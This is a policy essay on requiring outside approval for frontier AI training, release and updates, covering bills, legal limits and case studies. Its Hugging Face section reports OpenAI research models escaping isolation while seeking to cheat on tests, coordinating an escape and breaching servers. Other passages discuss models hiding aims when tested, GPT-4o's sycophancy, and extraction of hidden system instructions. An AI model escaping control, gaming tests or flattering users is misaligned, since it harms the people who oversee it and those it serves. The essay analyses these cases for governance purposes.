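Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises schemes in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that such a scheme would fail because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that auditors, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, would fall back on unprincipled judgement, and that companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares blocking only dangerous releases to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

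The objection is much stronger for the risk that a model is hiding its aims than for the risk of misuse. To assess misuse, an approver can pay skilled people to attack the safeguards and count how often they succeed. There is no comparable count for hidden aims, since the model may behave well only because it recognises the test. If the law required proof that a model was not hiding its aims, an honest approver would have to refuse every highly capable model, but if it required only a reasonable argument, the approver would struggle to refuse any. A legislature that wants a standard in between has to specify which risks it will tolerate, and few of the proposals do this.

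### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The most detailed bill before the US Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their duties grow with their size, which the bill measures over the previous three years.

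| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an Independent Verification Organization (IVO) |

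The requirements apply only to companies that pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A company that spent $20 billion on models, used them only internally and sold nothing would need neither a safety framework nor an IVO. A company that matched the leading models with less computing power would not be covered by the bill at all. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

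The Under Secretary would license the IVOs. Each developer would choose one and have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

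The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any criticism, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must send an extra report within seven days.

None of this requires a developer to delay a release. The reports follow the IVO's timetable, and a developer could release several models between one report and the next. The developer must publish its own risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" each release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The register is the closest thing to a licence, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a current statement. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no safety information.

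The compulsory reviews would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to comply after the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence. If the president had signed the bill in January 2027, the first compulsory review could easily have come in the second half of 2028.

### The Secretary's power to stop a model

An IVO that finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and may also act without a referral. This power is a veto, because the model stays in use unless the Secretary acts.

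Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. Normally the developer would already have had notice and a chance to fix the problem, though the Secretary can skip this in an emergency by giving written reasons. The order must explain its preliminary basis and state what would end it. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The order expires by 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order requires a full written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

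The developer has less access to the courts. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final order, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary may pick the person who runs the hearing. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire after 44 days, a court might never decide whether the facts had justified it. The action against Anthropic in June lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without a judge looking at the evidence. Anthropic would at least have received the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days.

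The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to send another export control letter on a different ground, such as keeping a model from foreign armies. A court would then have to decide whether the stated ground was the real one.

### Asking the question before every launch

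Third Way, a think tank, identifies the central omission in the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two representatives. Neither requires anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should be blocked. Third Way wants a mandatory review to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" and a ban on releasing any model that fails. Decisions would be time-limited and reversible where possible, and companies that defend critical infrastructure would get access first.

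Third Way would accept either CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, or IVOs as the reviewer. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a president could pressure it. IVOs would be less exposed to White House pressure but more dependent on the companies that pay them. The think tank also denies wanting to give the government a "standing veto", which is hard to reconcile with a mandatory CAISI review that models must pass, though it seems to be objecting to a veto without rules.

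OpenAI made almost the opposite proposal in a June 2026 blueprint, which Khan (2026) analyzes clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

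Khan concedes that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, but objects that in the worst cases neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. The deadline adds to the problem because it removes the check just when CAISI is busiest.

Suppose, for example, that the deadline is 45 days, each review takes one team 30 days, and CAISI has two teams. Three developers submit models on the same day. The teams finish two reviews on day 30 and begin the third, which would end on day 60. On day 45, the third developer may release its model with the review half done. This could happen without planning, since developers often launch close together to keep up with one another. Under an approval requirement, the third developer would wait until day 60. As a compromise, Khan suggests a time-limited extension when the reviewer runs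 late. In this example, 15 days would be enough.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a waiting period. A developer would file a model's hash with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. Nobody has to judge whether the model is safe, which avoids the problem Westover raises about standards of proof. But under a 10-day period, a developer that found something alarming on day nine could still use the model on day 11, unless another rule stopped it.

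### Who examines, and who pays

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) emphasizes examiners' oversight of developers more than the decision to release a model. The government would set minimum safety standards, which could become stricter but never reduce the public's margin of safety. Teams of officials would test models and inspect each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. A developer that met the standards could release its models without asking for approval. But if officials and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop until they settled the dispute.

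ARI's plan would use private verifiers only where the government certifies that enough competent ones exist. At first, the government and a private verifier chosen by the developer would each conduct an examination. Later, two private verifiers could examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between their reports would trigger an investigation.

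ARI wants developers to pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs. It also wants a cap on the share of income that a verifier may earn from any one developer, regular rotation of examiners, and limits on people moving between examiner and developer jobs. The FRONTIER Act leaves most of this to later regulations, but it requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of any IVO that passes models with inadequate safeguards.

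The FRONTIER Act and ARI's proposal differ most sharply on liability. The Act protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Proving negligence would not be enough, though a Paris court held TÜV Rheinland liable on that ground over faulty breast implants. The protection might persuade cautious firms to enter a new market. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners are checking the same risks, and withdraw it once the public depends on the private verifier.

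Any of these designs could fail for lack of staff. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too small for systematic testing. Third Way wants at least $100 million a year, as does the conservative America First Policy Institute, and the original draft of the Great American AI Act proposed the same minimum. If five developers each released four frontier models a year and CAISI did nothing but test them, it would have $750,000 per model on its present budget and $5 million on a budget of $100 million. Khan expects most of the money to go to experts and classified computing facilities, since running tests is fairly cheap. Rules that allow faster hiring would help, but the government would still be bidding against frontier developers for the same few people.

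| Proposal | Who decides on release | If nobody acts | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Regulator | No training and no release | The developer: that the model meets every listed requirement |
| Third Way | CAISI or IVOs | No release | That the model is safe to release |
| ARI | Developer, within federal standards | Release goes ahead | To stop it in an emergency, the government: present or imminent severe harm |
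| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Release goes ahead | To stop it, the Secretary: imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Developer | Release goes ahead after the deadline | Nothing, but the developer must publish CAISI's findings |

### What US law allows

A president cannot create an approval requirement alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. Control over frontier AI releases would probably be such a question.

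The statute also has to leave the final decision to a government agency. Courts have long distrusted laws that give government power to private parties. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private body's role in running a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission still made the decisions. An IVO that could block a release with no appeal to an agency would be open to challenge. This is one good reason for the FRONTIER Act to send IVOs' warnings to the Secretary, despite the political risk.

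Under the First Amendment, the harder question is whether releasing a model counts as speech, which nobody knows yet. If it does, requiring approval could be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The nearest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code in the 1990s without an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before there was a final answer. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated code as speech but let the government regulate what the code does when somebody runs it.

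On that reasoning, an approval rule is safest if it concerns what a model can do, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A rule about the opinions a model expresses, like part of China's test for chatbots, would almost certainly fail. A developer that wants to publish weights also has a stronger claim to be publishing something than one that launches a hosted service.

Even a permissible licensing system for speech needs strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor must license a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the censor carries the burden of proof, and that a judge must decide promptly. ARI proposes something similar for emergency orders. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend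 it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm to do so, and the order would also lapse if the judges took too long. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be much harder to defend if judges decided that releasing a model was speech.

Calling a system voluntary doesn't remove the problem. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that could not ban books itself but sent distributors warnings about them. A developer willing to sue might be able to challenge a request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 on the same grounds.

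The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process also requires the government to give notice, reasons and a chance to reply before it takes someone's property. Officials can act first in a real emergency. In 1908, the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry before a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. The right also applies in national security cases. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its American wind farms. An approver could therefore keep some test questions secret, but probably not its whole case against a release.

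The proposed safeguards would mostly turn these principles into routine procedures. Khan wants regulators to consult the public and give reasons whenever they change binding rules, partly because open consultation makes it harder for companies to shape the rules privately. ARI would give emergency powers only to senior officials in offices named by statute, and would end the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date guards against a regulator outliving its purpose, but it also gives developers a deadline for lobbying against renewal.

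### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. These limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

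OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gave the correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

An outsider with access to the model could check its perplexity on text the developer had never seen, which makes perplexity a convenient trigger for a review. But it is a poor measure of danger, because further training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't show whether the safeguards are sufficient, which is the judgment that requires an approver.

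Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI tied the first threshold to a definite condition, whether people can still monitor what models do. But somebody has to decide when monitoring has failed. Rival developers would have the expertise but also an interest in the answer, and an agreement among them to hold back products might break antitrust law. If CAISI did the job on the terms of OpenAI's June blueprint, it would report on the safeguards and the developer would decide whether they were good enough.

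## Which steps and which updates should need approval?

An approval requirement has to specify which events trigger it. Public launch is an obvious one, because it exposes the most people to the model and nobody can do it in secret. A requirement that covered only launches would miss models like the one that broke into another company's computers in July 2026, which OpenAI never meant to launch. It would also miss the changes developers make after launch, which sometimes matter more than the launch did.

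### A model that OpenAI never meant to release

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models for internal use only. It then gave one of them very hard cybersecurity tests, without the safeguards that protect customers' models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of the model, looking for ways to cheat, escaped the environment meant to isolate them. From 10 July they worked their way into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

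The copies ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and obtained some private data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. The company traced the intrusion to its models the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this was. Anthropic and Meta later reported that their models had also broken into real systems during testing before release.

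The break-in did not involve a launch, so a review at launch could not have prevented it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. US officials had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 8 July, but this did not stop OpenAI from running the model with weaker safeguards in its own tests. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. An approver who examined only the customer version would therefore have seen a much safer system than the one OpenAI was testing.

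OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but nobody had switched them on for these tests. The company estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

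Not For Private Gain lists several decisions by OpenAI's employees that were not decisions to release anything. The employees chose how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they found models coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume.

OpenAI's response included controls on training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause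 the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic disagreed that a pause was necessary, saying in August that its most capable models would not need one if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both positions make further development depend on safeguards but leave open who confirms that those safeguards are in place.

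### Approval before training and internal use

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team documents how it will isolate and monitor the model and train it to behave. A colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a flaw that undermines the argument, the company has to begin pausing the affected runs.

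The dissent report is a good idea because it gives one person the job of disagreeing. But the reviewers with a veto are all OpenAI executives. The company's Safety and Security Committee may read the documents, but its approval is not required.

An outside approver could not test the model at this stage because it would not exist yet. More broadly, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of outside verification is premature, since companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify.

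The doubt matters less if the approver inspects the conditions in which the model will run. Before the July tests, an inspector could have asked whether the monitors were on, who was allowed to stop the tests and what each model could reach on the network. The inspector could have answered those questions without a theory of how models come to have bad aims. But the inspector might still have approved the isolation, because OpenAI had tested it and nobody yet knew about the flaws that the models found.

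Whether a model gets this kind of review should also not depend on the developer's estimate of its ability. OpenAI's rules for developing a Critical model applied only once somebody had decided that a model had reached that level. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models behind the break-in had reached it. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. If approval depends on a finding of danger, a developer that underestimates its model will skip the review when it is most needed. The amount of computing power in a training run is a cruder trigger, but the developer knows it in advance.

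A regulator could not sensibly approve every experiment, since a large developer runs far too many. It could approve the environment instead, with its isolation, monitoring and rules for stopping, and let the developer run whatever fits inside those conditions. Four events would then need separate consent:

- starting or continuing a training run above a set size
- giving staff a new frontier model with access to company systems
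- testing dangerous capabilities with safeguards reduced or removed
- using the new model to develop its successors

Anthropic has adopted a rule for the last of these, a 14-day wait announced on 30 November that is narrower than a ban on internal use. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's promise that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei concedes that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more that he discusses elsewhere in the essay. The rule would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which the model was taking a test.

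METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' published policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. But internal models can still be checked last. For example, Anthropic plans to check a sample of its training data against the principles it has published for Claude, starting with its mainline models and later extending the check to internal models used for purposes such as evaluation.

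### What can change after approval

A Qualified Person certifies each batch of a medicine against a fixed formula, but a hosted AI model has several parts that its developer can change on any day.

| What changes | Example | Can risk rise while the original weights stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer trains a new version | Does not apply, because the weights are what changes |
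| Fine-tuning | A customer trains the model further on its own data | Yes, if the new training is stored in a small add-on file |
| System instructions | The developer rewrites the standing text that tells the model how to behave | Yes |
| Tools | The model gains the ability to run code or send email | Yes |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter or switches off a monitor | Yes |
| Usage limits | The model may work for a day without supervision, where the limit was an hour | Yes |

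Raising a usage limit so that a model can keep trying for longer could make it more dangerous, even if nobody has changed the model or its filters. OpenAI found that the copies responsible for the July break-in were mostly those using an enormous amount of reasoning effort. Some of them tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

Requiring approval only for new weights would leave out most of the changes in the table, but requiring it for every change would make the approver review even spelling corrections to the instructions. Developers and regulators have both tried to separate important changes from trivial ones, and two well-known failures show how they can get it wrong.

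### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could harm someone in a mental health crisis.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. OpenAI had run automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and recorded which answers they preferred, how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and how they used the model.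 Nearly all the results were good, but no test used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company chose its measurements over their concerns and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval was an especially poor guide here because people often enjoy flattery. The developers had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so the model may have learned to seek the same approval that the test measured.

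OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The bad update was in use for about five days, from the start of its release to its complete withdrawal.

The system instructions may have helped cause the problem as well as fix it. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the rollback and found differences that might explain the flattery. OpenAI attributes the problem more to training.

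An outside approver who repeated OpenAI's tests would have approved the update too. An approver who interviewed the testers might have refused, if the rules allowed refusal based on judgement without a failed test. But the approver would probably never have seen the update. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it would not have needed approval under a rule that let the developer decide which updates were significant.

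OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to let behaviour problems block future releases. It would be unworkable for an outside approver to treat every launch as large. The more useful lesson is that a developer's guess about an update's effect is weak evidence of its actual effect.

### An approved program and an unapproved file

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft had certified the part of Falcon that works at this level, and customers could delay new versions of the program until others had tried them. But Falcon also loads content files, which specify the kinds of attack it should look for. CrowdStrike sent these to everyone without new certification by Microsoft, and customers could not delay them. The company had a good reason, because attackers change their methods quickly and the files were supposed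 to let Falcon respond "at operational speed", as quoted in Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine content file that made Windows machines crash (CrowdStrike, 2024). Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The file used 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody had noticed the mismatch because the tests and earlier files accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the program never had to read it. The Hacker News (2024) explains that the July file was the first to require a particular value there. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed the whole computer.

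CrowdStrike checked the file, but less thoroughly than it checked the program. An automatic validator passed the file because the validator itself had a fault. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on tests from March, the validator and the success of earlier files of the same type. Each success made the next file seem safer, although none of the earlier files had used the part that failed.

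The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. About 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company has since improved its tests and now releases content in more stages, with a check at each one (CrowdStrike, *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291*, 2024).

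An AI model's weights correspond to the approved program, and a new set of instructions or a connection to a new tool could correspond to the content file. Releasing each of these changes to a small share of customers first would limit the damage from anything the checks miss.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve some updates to medical devices in advance. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers must generally make a new submission each time they significantly modify an approved device. That rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every few months with new data. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

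The FDA published its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In a plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

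Suppose a company sells a program that finds signs of stroke in brain scans. It expects hospitals to buy new types of scanner, so its plan lets it retrain the program on images from those scanners. The plan requires a test on 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The updated program must find at least 92 percent of the strokes and raise false alarms on no more than 10 percent of healthy patients. It must also perform as well as before on images from the old scanners.

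The company can release the update if it finds 93 percent of the strokes, gives false alarms on 9 percent of healthy patients and performs no worse on the old scanners, but not if it finds only 91 percent, however small the shortfall. If the company wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover them.

Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that only some types of change are suitable for such a plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the guidance identifies changes that still need a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding. But the approved plan is part of the device's authorisation, and a manufacturer that departs from it loses the exemption.

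Advance approval depends on knowing what to measure. That is clear for a program that detects strokes, but less clear for a general-purpose model. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o in early 2025, it would presumably have chosen the tests it was already using, and the April update would have passed. For a general-purpose model, the approver should therefore reserve advance approval for changes with narrow effects.

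### Five updates to one model

For example, an approver might clear a hosted model for use with web search, a fixed set of filters and a limit of one hour of unsupervised work. The approver and the developer might also agree on four routes for later changes.

| Update | Route | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the weights so that the model costs less to run | Pre-approved | The developer releases it if all agreed test results, including refusals, stay within one percentage point of the approved version |
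| Rewrite the system instructions to make answers shorter | Notify | The developer gives seven days' notice and starts with 1 percent of users, and the approver may object |
| Let the model run code and work for 24 hours unsupervised | Full review | Nothing changes until the approver consents |
| Retrain the model with users' ratings as an extra reward | Full review | Nothing changes until the approver consents |
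| Block a newly discovered way around the biological weapons filter | Emergency | The developer acts at once and the approver reviews the change afterwards |

How much scrutiny an update gets depends on what it could let the model do and how well that can be measured in advance. Compressing the weights changes every file in the model but gets the least scrutiny, because tests can show whether the smaller version behaves like the original. Letting the model run code needs a full review, even though it changes no weights.

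The notify route gives the approver a veto, and the update goes ahead if the approver does nothing. Shorter answers will probably do little harm, and most people will still be using the old instructions during the first week. An overloaded approver might miss a bad change, but the developer could reverse it within hours.

The developer would propose an approval route for each update, and the approver could move it to a stricter one. Any update that doesn't fit a description in the plan should go to full review. Otherwise, the developer will have a reason to keep the descriptions vague. The approver should also inspect a random sample of the pre-approved updates. CrowdStrike's validator passed a faulty file, and nobody had a reason to recheck its results because it had worked before.

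### When acting first is safer

Waiting for approval can cause harm when a model is already doing damage. If OpenAI had needed consent to withdraw the GPT-4o update, and the approver had been closed for the weekend, millions of people would have kept using the bad version. A developer should therefore be able to switch a model off, return to an approved version or tighten a safeguard without asking first. It would report the change within, say, 24 hours, and the approver would decide within two weeks whether the change could stay.

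The emergency route has to exclude anything that gives the model more freedom. If a developer sincerely believes that customers urgently need a filter loosened, the change should get a faster review instead of going through the emergency route.

Tightening a safeguard can also do harm. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computers against attack. A new filter might also make a model refuse to talk to someone in distress. These risks justify reviewing the change afterward, but they seldom justify delaying it until the review is done.

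Rollback needs preparation. The previous version may contain a weakness that the update was supposed to fix, so the approver should name a fallback version in advance and withdraw it if somebody finds a serious fault in it. The signing system must also allow rollback. Under The Update Framework, a device rejects old lists of approved files, so returning to an earlier model requires a new list that names it. If the approver signs that list beforehand, the developer can roll back at any hour without waiting for approval.

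Stopping a model should be much easier than restarting it. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation on 5 July 2026 after the outage, fixed what it found, and let the cybersecurity tests resume. Within days the models had escaped again and entered Hugging Face. Restarting was probably the decision that most needed a second opinion, because the people who made it did not know about the warning signs from May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. By November it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

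### A large change in small pieces

Lighter requirements for small updates give a developer a reason to split a large update into several small ones. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, and the plan allows each update to lower that figure by up to one percentage point. After 12 updates, each within the limit, the model might refuse only 86 percent and answer the other 14 percent, seven times as many as the version the approver examined.

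The approver can prevent this drift by comparing each update with the last version that had a full review. The developer could use a total allowance of one point in one update or spread it over twelve, but a model that refused 96 percent would have to go back for review. A time limit would help with changes that no test measures. For example, the approver could require a full review every six months, even if every update had stayed within the plan.

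Small changes can also combine badly even when nobody is trying to evade the rules. OpenAI tested several adjustments to GPT-4o separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Tools can interact similarly. A model that can read private documents may be safe, and so may one that can send email, but a model that can do both could send the documents to a stranger.

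Customers receive only the combinations of changes that the developer puts into use. The developer should test each of these as a whole, with its current weights, instructions, tools and filters. The approver doesn't need to test every possible combination, and couldn't, because ten changes can combine in 1,023 ways.

Some developers will split updates deliberately to avoid review. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. US law makes it a crime to divide transactions for that purpose. An AI law could likewise treat related updates as a single change and count successive training runs on the same model together, so that a developer could not stay below a computing threshold by pausing and restarting. Proving a developer's purpose would be hard, so the fixed comparison with the last reviewed version matters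 more, because it detects the drift whether or not anyone intended it.

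## What does outside approval cost in speed and security?

Requiring outside approval delays the release of finished models. The delay is up to 30 days under the US government's voluntary framework, and was 90 days in an earlier draft of the executive order behind it. Either would be short for a new drug, but AI developers replace their models so often that customers could lose interest in a model during a 90-day review. Outside approval improves security by stopping a lone employee from releasing a model, but it also gives more people a chance to steal one.

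### A month in the life of a model

Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models from January to 22 September 2026, an average of one every 19 days, according to the Chinese news report *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026). Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (IT之家, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in a single week of September.

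If each of the 14 models had needed a 30-day review, the approver would have been examining one or two at any time, on average (30 / 19 = 1.6). With a 90-day review, it would have been examining nearly five. Anthropic, at its recent pace, would finish three more models while it waited for permission to release one.

A uniform delay doesn't make releases rarer. If every model comes out 30 days late, customers still get a new one every 19 days, and each is a month older when it arrives. A developer loses far more when it waits and its rivals don't. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from Vercel, a web hosting company, that give AI models a half-life of just six weeks. Suppose this means that daily use of a model halves every 42 days as newer ones replace it. A developer that alone waits 30 days then loses the busiest part of the model's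 life, and the share of use it loses is:

1 − 2<sup>−30/42</sup> = 0.39

After 90 days the loss is 77 percent. Vercel's customers build software and probably switch models faster than most people, so these figures are higher than they would be for most users. If all rivals wait equally long, the loss is much smaller, because the newer models that would have drawn customers away are delayed too. OpenAI therefore had a good commercial reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.

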